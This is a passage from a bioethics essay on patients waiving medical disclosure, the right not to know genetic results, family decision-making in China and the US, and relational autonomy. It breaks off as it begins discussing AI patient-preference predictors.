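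If the patient still refuses to be informed, he must say so expressly, and the doctor may then stop explaining. She should record his refusal in his own words, because she may later have to prove it. He must also still consent to the treatment, so in Germany too the doctor recommends a treatment and asks him to agree to it.

A German doctor is in a weaker legal position than an English one if a court rejects a patient's waiver. In England, the patient would have to show that he would have refused the operation if warned. In Germany, his consent would be invalid, and the doctor would have to argue that he would have agreed to the operation even if properly informed. The BGH's *Wirksamkeit einer Einwilligung bzw. hypothetischen Einwilligung des Patienten* (2025) limits this defence to the procedure the doctor actually carried out, so it wouldn't help her to show that he would have accepted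 radiotherapy. If he had three reasonable options and never said what he cared about, she would find it hard to prove that he would have chosen surgery.

These German rules have been in the Civil Code since 2013 and may change. In July 2026, Heitmann, Gumnior and other Green members of the Bundestag proposed amending the act that introduced them (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Patientenrechtegesetzes*).

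## The right not to know

A patient can waive disclosure about an operation he is going to have, but people can also refuse information about themselves when nobody is proposing treatment. Suppose a woman of thirty has a father with Huntington's disease, an incurable and eventually fatal brain disease that usually starts in middle age. A single faulty gene causes it, and each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting that gene. A blood test would show whether she has the gene, but she doesn't want to know.

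Her refusal differs from that of the man who asks his urologist to choose, who might gladly read every statistic about prostate cancer so long as someone else decides. She wants to make her own decisions about marriage, children and retirement without knowing a fact that bears on all of them. His urologist uses the information for his benefit, but if she refuses the test, nobody has the result to use, so she can't defend her refusal by saying that someone else will choose better. Her reason is more likely to be that an even chance leaves room for hope, and that she could never forget a bad result.

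Sometimes doctors already have information that a patient has asked not to receive. Berkman, in *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, describes a patient whose doctors sequence his whole genome because they suspect a rare disorder. Beforehand, he ticks a box declining any unrelated results. The doctors then find that he has a high risk of a hereditary colon cancer, which is treatable if caught early and nearly always fatal if caught late.

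### The treaty provisions

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), better known as the Oviedo Convention, binds the countries that have ratified it. Article 10(2) entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but also provides that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed."

Article 10(3) allows the law to restrict this protection in exceptional cases, in the patient's own interests. Article 26 allows further restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society to prevent crime or to protect public safety, public health, or the rights and freedoms of others.

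The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention gives the example of a patient who validly consents to the removal of a cyst without wanting to know what kind it is. It adds that if a patient can take preventive measures only by learning that he is predisposed to a disease, national law may allow his doctor to tell him against his wishes. That exception might cover the man at risk of colon cancer, but it wouldn't cover the woman at risk of Huntington's, because nothing she could learn would help her prevent it.

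UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights, also from 1997, is narrower and isn't legally binding. Under Article 5(c), each person's right "to decide whether or not to be informed" of genetic results and their consequences "should be respected."

Mirshekari and Zargari (2025), in *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, argue that neither the convention nor UNESCO's article establishes a right not to know, and that the convention protects only a preference. The wording doesn't support this very well. Article 10(3) of the convention refers to the plural "rights" in the previous paragraph, and the Explanatory Report uses the phrase "right not to know." UNESCO's article also contains the word "right," although it protects the decision whether to be informed.

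Mirshekari and Zargari are more convincing when they say the exceptions are vague. The convention doesn't specify how serious a danger to others must be before a doctor may override a patient's wish, and national laws differ. By their account, a French law of 2002 makes an exception only where other people are at risk of transmission, while a Belgian law of the same year also makes one for serious risks to the patient's own health. A Belgian doctor would therefore have better legal grounds for warning the man about colon cancer. Germany included the right not to know in the first section of its Genetic Diagnostics Act, according to *The right not to know*, a guide from the German bioethics centre DRZE. As of 2025, Australia had no statute or common-law rule that specifically recognised the right.

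### Can autonomy justify ignorance?

People who defend the right not to know usually appeal to autonomy. In 2001, John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued that this appeal is self-defeating. They accepted that someone can autonomously choose a less free life, such as by joining a religious order or the army. But they thought ignorance was different because a person who lacks information crucial to a choice cannot govern herself. A woman who doesn't know she has a gene that will shorten her life, for example, might spend her thirties saving for a long retirement she won't have.

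The bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes argues for a duty to know, which is different from a duty to decide. She compares someone who refuses genetic information to a driver who chooses to wear a blindfold. On her view, people who can govern themselves have a duty to do so, and must therefore learn whatever would probably make a significant difference to their decisions, if they can do so with reasonable effort.

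The comparison with driving blindfolded exaggerates what the woman could do with the result, because she can't avoid Huntington's the way a driver who takes off the blindfold can avoid an obstacle. She could still save less, travel sooner, or reconsider having children, so Rhodes is right that the result matters to her decisions.

*From a Right to a Preference* (Dive, 2021) recounts a still stronger argument from the philosopher David Ost. He reasons that refusing relevant information is irrational, that irrational people aren't autonomous, and that people have rights only because they are autonomous. Anyone who claims a right to ignorance would therefore lose the standing to claim it. But she would lose her other rights too, and nobody thinks that people lose the right to vote by refusing to read the leaflet in a medicine box.

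The legal scholar Roberto Andorno replies to such critics that choosing ignorance is itself an exercise of autonomy. He imagines a man named Peter who joins a study of mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease and declines to learn his own result. If autonomy means directing one's own life, it presumably includes deciding what one finds out. But Andorno doesn't want doctors to assume that patients prefer ignorance. As Dive explains, he thinks a patient has to "activate" the right by saying explicitly that she doesn't want to know.

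Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, argues that someone who declines a genetic test can still be the author of her own life. This seems right about the woman at risk of Huntington's. She lacks an important fact, but nobody else's wishes direct her life as the husband's direct the Deferential Wife's.

The philosopher Tuija Takala offers another, less successful defence. She argues that people have no duty to know their genetic information and concludes that they have a right not to know it. Dive points out that this is a fallacy. A duty to know might rule out a right not to know, but the absence of that duty doesn't establish the right. Similarly, a man has no duty to listen to the musician under his window, but that doesn't give him a right to silence.

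### A compromise between liberty and duty

Davies and Savulescu (2021) try to reconcile the two sides in *The Right Not to Know*. Savulescu had earlier sided with the critics, writing with a co-author in 2001 that people need true beliefs to make evaluative choices about their lives. Davies and Savulescu attribute the disagreement to two conceptions of autonomy. On the liberty view, a person is autonomous when she does what she prefers. On the duty view, autonomy is an obligation to govern oneself rationally. They argue that the liberty view doesn't support an unlimited right not to know, and that the duty view doesn't rule out such a right altogether.

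They first distinguish informational decisions, which are about whether to learn something, from practical decisions, which use what one has learned. The woman can find out in detail what Huntington's does to people and what she risks by not being tested, and then make a well-informed decision not to learn her result, so Andorno is right about that decision. Her later decisions about children or money will be less autonomous than they could have been, and Harris and Keywood are right about those.

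Davies and Savulescu then test the liberty view against an example from Mill. A traveller is about to step onto a bridge that you know is unsafe. Mill allows you to hold him back long enough to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river, but if he still wants to cross you must let him. Davies and Savulescu think you may grab him because you can safely assume that he would rather be grabbed than fall, so the example doesn't show that you may inform people whether they like it or not. The woman may prefer to remain in doubt about her result, because she may badly want children and know that she couldn't bring herself to have them after a bad result. She can also take the test next year, whereas the traveller has to be warned before he crosses.

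Davies and Savulescu think that anyone who holds the liberty view should accept that patients must at least know what they are refusing information about. They imagine a doctor who tells a patient that "something has come up" in his test results. If the patient refuses to hear more, he doesn't know whether he is refusing news of a vitamin deficiency or of cancer, so his refusal isn't even minimally informed.

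One could still defend an absolute veto as protection against overbearing doctors, who might misjudge when to speak or ignore what patients want. Davies and Savulescu take this argument seriously but reject it. A doctor's questions often convey information, so she could hardly do her job if patients had an absolute right not to receive any.

The duty view runs into trouble if a person either has enough information to be autonomous or isn't autonomous at all. Davies and Savulescu compare Joe, who refuses a test for Huntington's today, with Elizabeth, who lived in the late nineteenth century, when no test existed. Both lack the same fact, so if that makes Joe nonautonomous, it seems to make Elizabeth and nearly everyone else in history nonautonomous too. A defender of the duty view could answer, as Rhodes does, that people need only the information they can reasonably obtain. But then Joe might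 know everything Elizabeth knew and more, and still count as nonautonomous when she didn't, so a new medical test would make people less autonomous just by existing.

Autonomy more plausibly comes in degrees. Joe would be more autonomous if he took the test, but a duty to be as autonomous as possible would require people to spend their lives collecting information. Davies and Savulescu instead suggest a duty to know enough to govern one's own life. Someone who knows she has a 50% chance of Huntington's can already take that risk into account, for instance by spending more while she is young.

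They leave open how much is enough, so the two sides can still disagree about particular cases. A defender of the duty view might say that 50% is too uncertain a basis for deciding whether to have a child. But both sides would now be arguing about how much a patient has to hear, and neither could hold that patients may always refuse information or may never refuse it.

### Between forcing the news and keeping quiet

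A doctor who respects a patient's refusal to be told can still ask for his reasons, as with a waiver of disclosure, and if he is afraid she may be able to help. She can also describe in general terms what he risks by not knowing. Mirshekari and Zargari suggest letting patients choose when to hear bad news, which would suit someone who wants to wait a few weeks rather than never know.

It also matters when a clinician asks whether a patient wants to know, because the question can reveal the test result. Suppose a clinic tests everyone first and then asks only the carriers whether they want their results. A woman who knows this policy has a 50% chance of carrying the Huntington's gene before the clinic calls and a 100% chance once it does. If the clinic instead asks everyone before testing, her chance is still 50% when she is asked. The table applies the same reasoning to other ways of asking,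 several of them from Davies and Savulescu.

| What the doctor does | What a patient who declines still learns |
|---|---|
| Offers the same screening to every pregnant woman | Nothing about her own case |
| Lists several possible causes of her symptoms and asks which she would want to hear about | That the doctor considers each of them possible |
| Lets her rule out hearing about just one of them | If the doctor later gives her no diagnosis, that she has that one |
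| Offers a test for the only condition that fits her symptoms | That she may well have it |
| Asks about a result she would mention only if it were bad | The result |

### An obligation to know and a right not to be told

Even if Rhodes is right that people sometimes have a duty to know, doctors may not be entitled to enforce it. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that a patient can have an obligation to hear something and still have a right not to be told it by her doctor. He compares this to the case of a man who knows he is infertile and hides it from his wife, who wants children. The man ought to tell her, but his doctor is not entitled to force him to, because he has a right to medical privacy even when he uses it to do wrong.

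Davies' own example of an obligation to know is a patient in a publicly funded health system who refuses to learn about a treatable condition, which may then get worse and cost everyone else more. If he has no good reason for refusing, he imposes an unreasonable burden on them. The woman at risk of Huntington's has no such obligation, because knowing sooner would not allow any treatment that lowers the cost of her illness.

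Davies thinks doctors shouldn't enforce the obligation or try to make patients feel guilty, partly because doctors usually can't tell whether a refusal is reasonable. Patients also hold the right not to know only against medical professionals, so the woman's father would not violate it if he told her about his own diagnosis and thereby revealed her risk.

In *Is there a right not to know?* (2020), a reply to Davies, Harris argues that patients have no moral right not to know and should have no legal one, because it would conflict with everyone's right to free speech. He concedes that a medical profession may grant patients such a right, but holds that free speech overrides it. But if a doctor's freedom of speech entitled her to tell a patient his diagnosis against his wishes, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also entitle her to tell his employer. Doctors accept limits on what they may say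 about patients, and a limit on what they may say *to* them seems no greater a loss of freedom.

### Relatives and sexual partners

In the cases discussed so far, the person who refuses information mostly risks harming only herself. Her claim to decide for herself is much weaker when others are in danger, and two kinds of such cases come up repeatedly.

Harris and Keywood imagine that a laboratory tests a man's blood for HIV by mistake, and his doctor learns that he is infected. He has said that he doesn't want to know his HIV status. He wants to keep having unprotected sex with several partners, but he doesn't want to harm them. Harris and Keywood offer two reasons for telling him. First, his ignorance frustrates his own wish not to hurt anyone, which makes him rather like Mill's traveller. Second, the doctor's duty to protect his partners is at least as strong as her duty to respect his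 preference. The second reason is better, because it would apply even if he didn't care about his partners.

If he instead agreed to behave as though he were infected, telling him would be harder to justify. A diagnosis can also endanger the patient if other people learn of it. Davies and Savulescu cite a study from the 1990s of women who were assaulted, or driven to suicide, after others discovered that they had HIV. That danger is a strong reason to be careful about who else finds out, but it hardly justifies leaving a partner at risk of infection.

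How much a person's refusal to be tested for an inherited disease affects relatives depends on what they already know. If a woman and her brother have a father with Huntington's disease, the brother has a 50% chance of carrying the gene whatever her result is. He can take the test himself, so he loses nothing if she refuses it. Her result matters more to her children. Each of them has a 25% chance of carrying the gene while she is untested, which rises to 50% if she has it and falls to almost zero if she doesn't. An adult child can take the test too, but if the child has the gene, the mother will probably find out that she also has it.

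The man at risk of colon cancer may be the first in his family to have any warning. His brothers and sisters could have the same variant and benefit from early screening, but they won't ask for it if they don't suspect a risk. One of them could die because he didn't know. Takala thinks doctors can usually protect relatives without telling the patient, and Dive agrees that this is sometimes possible. In most families, keeping the news from him would take some luck, since a sister who gets an alarming letter from a genetics clinic is likely to call her brother.

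Mirshekari and Zargari regard this as a serious practical objection to the right. Relatives notice each other's symptoms and talk about their health, and no court could sensibly forbid them to. But the objection applies to a right held against everyone, and Davies defends a right held only against professionals. Mirshekari and Zargari accept that the right is more feasible to enforce against professionals.

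### Unsought findings in genome sequencing

Unlike a test for one gene, sequencing a whole genome can reveal many things nobody was looking for, and patients can't consider every possible finding in advance. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome look for a minimum list of dangerous variants for which early treatment helps. It advised against asking patients whether they wanted these results. Critics protested, one group calling the recommendation "paternalistic overreach," and the college then changed its position so that patients could opt out before the laboratory analysed their sample.

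Berkman thinks the college gave in too easily. He would have doctors tell patients that the laboratory will look for and return a standard set of high-value findings, without asking whether they want them. A finding has high value if strong evidence shows that the variant greatly raises the risk of a serious disease, and if medicine can prevent or reduce the harm. This excludes Huntington's disease. If a patient says unprompted that he doesn't want to know, Berkman would have the doctor offer thorough counselling and respect the refusal if the patient holds to it. He would also have doctors ask about preferences when treatment is less likely to follow, as with patients who are already dying or who object to treatment on religious grounds.

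His case rests partly on surveys. In one, 96% of respondents wanted to learn about genetic risks they could act on, and 90% about risks they couldn't. In another, of nearly 5,000 members of the public, 98% wanted to hear about preventable life-threatening conditions. He also argues that people overestimate how badly they will take bad news, much as healthy people overestimate how bad life with a colostomy would be. Asking people what they want to know also has drawbacks, because they often sign consent forms without reading them and may want something different once they have children.

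Berkman acknowledges that the surveys asked about hypothetical results. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the well-known reluctance of people at risk of Huntington's to take the test. He is more convincing about findings that could save a life. Unwanted news can't be forgotten, but a patient may die if he misreads a form and misses a warning as a result. Doctors also don't ask permission before telling someone that a scan for another problem has shown a possible tumour, and Berkman sees no reason to treat genetic findings differently.

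Dive reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She argues that a wish not to know is only a preference, which doctors should weigh against other considerations, and that calling it a right falsely suggests that it overrides them all. She also denies that a right not to know follows from the right to know. In her view, the right to know is only a liberty to seek information, which obliges no particular doctor to supply it. A right not to know would be a claim-right, since it would oblige doctors to keep quiet.

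Neither argument is decisive. Davies also thinks serious harm to others can outweigh the right, so he and Dive disagree partly about whether to use the word "right". And the right to know isn't always a mere liberty, because the Oviedo Convention entitles patients to information already collected about them. The difference between a right and a preference matters mainly when telling a patient would benefit only the patient. Dive would allow telling the patient if the finding strongly predicted a disease that reasonable, affordable measures could prevent, though in 2021 she thought few findings, if any, met that standard.

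Mirshekari and Zargari add that the right is redundant, because human rights law already protects people's privacy and their freedom to refuse information. If so, the patient is protected even without a separate right not to know, and his doctor still needs a good reason to override that protection.

The man who ticked the box is a hard case for all of them. If the form mentioned only "unrelated results," he may not have realised that these could include a preventable cancer, in which case his refusal was barely informed. His doctors can't now check what he meant without giving the news away. Telling him seems easier to defend than silence, especially if his relatives may be at risk too. If a counsellor had explained beforehand that the test might find something treatable that would otherwise kill him, and he had still said no, his doctors would have much less reason to tell him for his own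 sake, though they might still have to warn his brothers and sisters.

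## When the family decides

A patient who would rather not make a medical decision may hand it to their family instead of their doctor. The man with prostate cancer could tell his urologist, "Ask my daughter." In many countries the urologist would speak to his daughter first without being asked, and the two of them would decide whether to tell him he had cancer. The daughter may make the same decision in both cases, but he authorized her to make it only in the first.

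### Four groups of older Americans

In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread, then asked what the doctor should tell the patient and who should mainly decide whether to use machines that would briefly prolong the patient's life.

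| Respondents who thought that | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| the doctor should tell the patient that death is likely | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| the patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support. At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family the truth, so the groups disagreed only about whether the doctor should also tell the patient.

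Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely than other Mexican Americans to favor telling the patient the diagnosis (83% against 60%). But they were no more likely to want the patient to decide (36% against 42%, a difference that could be due to chance). As in the American survey of 2002, wanting to know was separate from wanting to choose.

The respondents were all over 64 and lived in one urban area, and many probably had different views from their grandchildren. They were also judging what was right for an imaginary patient, which may not be what they wanted for themselves. Withholding a cancer diagnosis isn't unique to any of these cultures, either. Blackhall and colleagues note that 90% of American doctors in a 1961 survey didn't tell patients they had cancer, and that by 1979, 97% made it their policy to tell them.

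### How far practice has moved

China has seen no such reversal. *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors* (Xu and Yuan, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 368 doctors aged 35 or under, who trained after Chinese textbooks had begun to teach informed consent. The questionnaire asked how they would handle serious news when a patient able to make decisions came with relatives. It counted anyone aged 60 or over as elderly, which would include the man with prostate cancer.

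| What the doctor would do | Younger adult | Elderly patient |
|---|---|---|
| Tell only the patient | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Tell the family too, unless the patient objects | 69.0% | 39.7% |
| Tell the family too, even if the patient objects | 9.5% | 27.2% |
| Tell the family first and let them tell the patient | 16.1% | 29.3% |

If relatives asked them to hide the illness for the patient's own good, 73.4% of the doctors surveyed would agree for a younger adult and 79.6% for an elderly one. The doctors passed the questionnaire on to one another, so the sample may not be typical, but the majorities are too large to dismiss.

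In China, cancer patients' views on being told about their illness may have changed more than their doctors' views. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, a review of twenty years of research, finds that a growing share of cancer patients say they would want to know, while cancer doctors still tend to defer to families who prefer that the patient not be told.

*The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals in Beijing and Tianjin in 2018. Most of the patients and caregivers thought it generally appropriate for families to control information and decisions. But most participants in all three groups said that if they were the patient, they would want to know and to have a chance to decide. They attributed the difference to "psychological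 resilience," believing that they could cope with bad news but many patients couldn't.

If most people think they are stronger than the average patient, families who decide by what is good for patients in general will often hide news from someone who wanted it. This also casts some doubt on the Los Angeles figures, since a respondent who wanted the doctor to spare the imaginary patient the news might have wanted to hear it themselves.

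One of the women in Beijing and Tianjin had acute leukemia. Her husband told her she had "some problems" that infusions would cure, so she saw no need for the bone marrow transplant her doctor recommended. She refused it again with each course of treatment, and accepted only after the fifth, when she had grown suspicious and found out the truth. By then more than a year had passed since her diagnosis.

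Other participants thought that keeping a diagnosis from patients had saved lives. One man told of an uncle who stopped eating when doctors suspected stomach cancer, and asked for food as soon as he heard it was only gastritis. The story shows that fear can make a sick man worse, but if the uncle had had cancer, someone would have had to keep lying to him to spare him that fear. Li and colleagues couldn't interview patients who still didn't know their diagnosis, some of whom may have been content.

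### What relational autonomy claims

Many philosophers think the usual picture of a patient deciding alone is unrealistic in any culture. They appeal to relational autonomy, the view that people develop and exercise self-government through their relationships with others. Versions of this view range from modest to quite strong.

The modest claim is a causal one, that other people help us choose. A man who can't say what he fears most about surgery may find out by talking to his daughter, who remembers how he reacted when his own father became incontinent. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) compare medical decisions to buying a house, which people don't do after just one conversation with the estate agent. They add that Western patients also usually consult family and friends before deciding, so the contrast with Asia may be more in theory than in practice.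 Someone who thinks autonomy means independent judgment can accept all this, just as they can accept that a night's sleep improves judgment.

The stronger claim is that some relationships are part of self-government itself. A coach can help someone win at chess, but an opponent is part of what winning is, since nobody can win alone. Allen and colleagues report that Wilkinson and Levy see "scaffolding", the people and tools we rely on to understand a choice and apply our values to it, as partly constituting autonomy and not merely assisting it. Oshana makes the same kind of claim when she says that whether the contented serf governs himself depends partly on who has power over him.

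The stronger claim is easier to accept about power than about scaffolding. Whether one man is in another's power is a fact about their relationship. But if the man with prostate cancer understands his options, it's hard to see why learning about them from his daughter rather than from a book would make him more autonomous.

Neither claim gives the daughter authority to decide. Menon (2020) uses relational autonomy to justify relatives supporting a competent patient's decision, which is much less than making it for him. Oshana's version even counts against a family that takes over unasked, because they have power over the patient that he never gave them.

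### Fan's family-determination

Ruiping Fan defends the family's authority more directly. In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), he argues that Western and East Asian medical ethics have different principles of autonomy, rather than one abstract principle that each culture interprets in its own way. Under the East Asian principle, the patient and family have the final say as a unit. The family judges what is good for the patient by standards its members share, not only by what the patient happens to want.

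If Fan is right, the decision was never the patient's alone to give away, so a doctor who lets relatives decide doesn't need the patient's permission and isn't making an exception to autonomy.

Fan's reply to a critic, Ho Chuen Kwan, is more moderate. There Fan holds that on important matters the individual and the family both have moral authority and each has a veto. He presents this as a middle way that rejects domination by parents as well as individual self-determination. Applied to an operation, the two rules give these results:

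| Patient | Family | If the patient decides | If each has a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants surgery | Wants surgery | Surgery | Surgery |
| Refuses surgery | Wants surgery | No surgery | No surgery |
| Wants surgery | Refuses surgery | Surgery | No surgery |

The rules differ only when a patient wants treatment and his family doesn't, and that can be the worst time to let the family decide. *Improving Chinese patients' autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* (2025) describes a woman in labor in Yulin in 2017 who was in such pain that she repeatedly asked her family for a caesarean. By its account the hospital staff recommended one too, but the family refused, and she jumped from the building and died. Fan could make an exception for emergencies, or say that this family failed in its duties. But that is when a patient most needs protection, and a double veto doesn't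 protect someone who wants an operation.

A veto is also of little use to a patient who doesn't know what he is vetoing. The woman with leukemia used hers to refuse the transplant for a year because her husband had misled her. Fan's later position therefore seems to require families to tell patients the truth, at least when a decision depends on it.

In *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, Kwan's own objection is that Confucian harmony means peaceful cooperation between people of different character and doesn't require them to agree. So a family could live in harmony even if the father chose an operation his daughter opposed. Fan concedes that the classical texts don't contain his idea directly, but he thinks a broader understanding of Confucian teaching about the family supports it. Even if Fan is right, his reading gives a doctor little guidance about a patient who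 isn't Confucian, or who is Confucian but wants to decide for himself.

### When family influence is undue

Other critics worry mainly that families put pressure on patients. A sick woman may depend on her sons for money, nursing and company, so contradicting them is hard. But many people weigh their children's interests heavily without anyone forcing them to, and a doctor who treats every such patient as a victim will misjudge most of them.

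In *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?* (2008), Anita Ho argues that deferring to family doesn't by itself mean a patient is under undue pressure, because concern for the family can be part of what she herself cares about. Ho thinks doctors should follow the patient's expressed wishes unless there is abuse or neglect. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, an article about a family member who seemed to override a patient, makes a similar distinction. A relative who says "You can't give up now" usually leaves the patient free to disagree, but a credible threat may not.

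The social worker Liz Blackler has a stricter test. In *Compromised Autonomy*, she says that families compromise a patient's autonomy when they unduly pressure the patient into decisions that don't fit the patient's existing values. Suppose the man has settled on monitoring, but agrees to surgery after his daughter tells him in tears that she couldn't bear the worry. Ho would have the urologist accept his new decision. Under Blackler's test, the urologist should ask whether he has always cared about sparing his daughter worry or simply gave in.

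Blackler's question is worth asking, but it is a poor reason to overrule the father's answer. People's values change, often because of people they love, and a father may not realize how much his daughter's peace of mind matters to him until he sees her cry.

Ho's position supports family authority less than it first appears to. Ho holds that doctors should follow the patient's *expressed* wishes, but a patient hasn't expressed any if everyone has hidden the diagnosis from them.

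### Relatives in Chinese law

Chinese law has gradually given patients a larger role in consenting to their own treatment. In 1982 the Ministry of Health required the patient's family or work unit to sign before any operation except surface surgery, but didn't require the patient's own consent. A 1994 regulation required consent from both the patient and a relative.

Article 1219 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since January 2021, requires medical staff to explain the risks and alternatives to the patient and obtain his express consent before surgery or other special treatment. Where this is "impossible or inappropriate", they must explain them to his close relatives and obtain their express consent instead.

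"Impossible" presumably covers a patient in a coma. "Inappropriate" is much looser, because doctors traditionally apply it to patients they think too fragile for bad news. Xu and Yuan point out that no provision explicitly allows doctors to hide a diagnosis at relatives' request, yet most of the doctors they surveyed would do so. The article also gives the decision to relatives because they are relatives. It doesn't mention friends, although a man might trust an old friend more than his brother.

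Relatives can also do harm by withholding a signature. In 2007 a woman with life-threatening complications in labor died, along with the fetus, after her partner refused a caesarean and the hospital didn't dare operate without his consent. Ten years later, China's Supreme People's Court ruled that hospitals aren't liable if doctors perform emergency surgery before they can get relatives' consent (National Health Commission, 2017).

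### Asking the patient first

American guidance is to ask the patient first. A 2008 commentary in *I.M. Matters*, a magazine for physicians, discusses a woman with terminal cancer whose sons insisted that her doctor follow their wishes about what to tell her. It says the doctor should have asked her at the beginning how she wanted to handle information and decisions. If she wants to know her diagnosis, the doctor must tell her, whatever her sons say. If she prefers to leave it to them, their instructions carry some weight.

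The AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) likewise advises doctors to ask patients what they want, preferably before there is any news. It also advises them to honor a request to tell a designated surrogate instead, if that seems to be what the patient genuinely wants.

A lawyer commenting on a teaching case at Drexel University explains what a doctor should do when told that a patient doesn't want to take part in decisions. The doctor should ask the patient himself whether he will decide or wants his daughter to, and record the conversation. Ideally, the patient tells his daughter his choice in front of the doctor and perhaps another witness. If he chooses her, the doctor may obtain informed consent from her, even though her father is capable of giving it.

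This goes further than the British guidance, which requires the urologist to tell the man that nobody else can decide for him. Gilbar and Miola (2017) argue that medical law and ethics serve patients from non-Western backgrounds badly when those patients want their families involved. The Drexel procedure would address much of that complaint, because a patient can have his family decide just by saying so.

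A daughter lacks a urologist's medical expertise but knows her father far better, though how well relatives predict a patient's wishes is a separate question. She may also have to nurse him or pay for his care, and she may inherit from him. None of this makes his authorisation invalid, but the urologist should make sure that he has thought about it. The urologist should also make sure that the daughter is willing, because making such a decision can distress a relative, as it did the American parents who felt like executioners.

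### The same decision, with and without permission

Suppose the daughter chooses monitoring and her father is never told he has cancer. In one version, he told the urologist before the biopsy, "Whatever you find, talk to my daughter and let her decide." In another, the daughter stopped the urologist in the corridor, and they agreed to tell her father the regular blood tests were for an enlarged prostate. His treatment and his daughter's love for him are the same in both.

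The father who spoke up knows about the arrangement and can end it by asking what the biopsy showed. The other father can't cancel an arrangement he has never heard of, and if he asks, he will be lied to. Even if silence and monitoring are exactly what he would have chosen, he has no control over whether they continue.

A defender of the custom could answer that the patient gave permission tacitly. He has lived all his life among people who deal with illness this way, and perhaps he did the same for his own father. People do authorise many things without saying so, but silence is good evidence of permission only if those who disagree would normally speak up, and a man who doesn't know he is ill has no occasion to. The interviews in Beijing and Tianjin add to the doubt, since people who approved of the custom for others mostly didn't want it for themselves. If he did keep the truth from his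 father, it may have been only because he thought his father couldn't bear it.

A signature doesn't always show who the patient wants to decide, either. Li and colleagues report that Chinese hospitals usually ask patients to appoint a proxy on admission. In most cases the appointment takes effect at once, and the doctor stops consulting the patient even though the patient can still decide. Surgical departments could turn away patients who refused to sign, except in emergencies, so the man may sign only to get his operation.

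### Offering information the patient may refuse

Doctors can avoid guessing by offering information without forcing it. Benjamin Freedman called this "offering truth" in a 1993 article on cancer patients who don't know their diagnosis. Blackhall and colleagues cite him when they advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to be informed and make decisions or would rather leave both to their families. The doctor might ask the man what he already understands about his illness, whether he would like to hear more, and, if not, whom she should talk to. She then tells him only as much as he wants to know. The AMA advises offering again later, according to a definite plan, so that an early refusal doesn't become permanent by default.

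The method also lets her promise the daughter in the corridor that she won't force the news on him, while making clear that she won't lie if he asks.

Asking the patient whether she wants to decide works less well when everyone expects her to say no. A mother whose sons are sitting beside the bed may say "Talk to my boys" because she wants them to decide, because she always does what they want, or because she can see that they dread the conversation. Sparing her sons is a reason of her own, and the doctor should respect it. Habitual obedience is more troubling, as it is in the case of the Deferential Wife, but an obedient mother can still choose to have her sons decide. Her answer is invalid only if she couldn't safely have given a different one, for instance if her sons would have stopped looking after her.

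The doctor can make it easier for the mother to say she wants to know. She can see the mother alone, with a professional interpreter instead of a son, and explain that she asks all her patients the same thing, so that wanting to know isn't defiance. She can also ask what the mother would want if her sons didn't mind either way. If the answer changes, the doctor has good reason to talk to the sons before she accepts the refusal.

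Allen and colleagues suggest that consent software built on language models could let patients state how directly they want to hear a diagnosis and how involved their relatives should be. Some patients might answer a program more frankly than they would a doctor, though a relative may see or enter the answers. They also consider starting from defaults based on regional and demographic patterns, which patients could then change. But in the Los Angeles survey, nearly half of the older Korean Americans thought the doctor *should* tell the patient, and a patient whose default is not to be told may never learn that there was a setting to change.

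For some patients, being offered the choice is itself harmful. Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of them health workers, for a study summarised in Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995). Many described a traditional view in which thought and language shape reality, so talking about a bad outcome can help bring it about. Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 of them about advance directives, in which people say beforehand what treatment they would want if they became gravely ill. Only three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten wouldn't discuss it because they considered it too dangerous.

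A doctor who asks such a patient, "If it were serious, would you want to know?" has already raised a possibility that he believes is dangerous to mention. She could instead ask how he likes doctors to talk to him, and whether someone else should hear what they have to say. But the vaguer her question, the less he knows about what he is refusing. She also can't avoid the problem by never asking Navajo patients, because Carrese and Rhodes add that some of them are comfortable with frank talk about risks and may even expect it.

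## AI systems that predict what a person would choose

Relatives who decide for someone usually try to choose what that person would have chosen, but they are only moderately good at it. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies of how well surrogates, the people who decide for patients who can't, predict what those patients want. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

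Some bioethicists think an algorithm could predict which treatment a patient would choose at least as well as relatives can. They proposed these preference predictors for patients who can't decide, such as someone in a coma who left no instructions. But a competent adult who dislikes choosing might want one too, because it is meant to pick what he would have picked and save him the trouble.

### Similar people or the patient's own records

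*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her with a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

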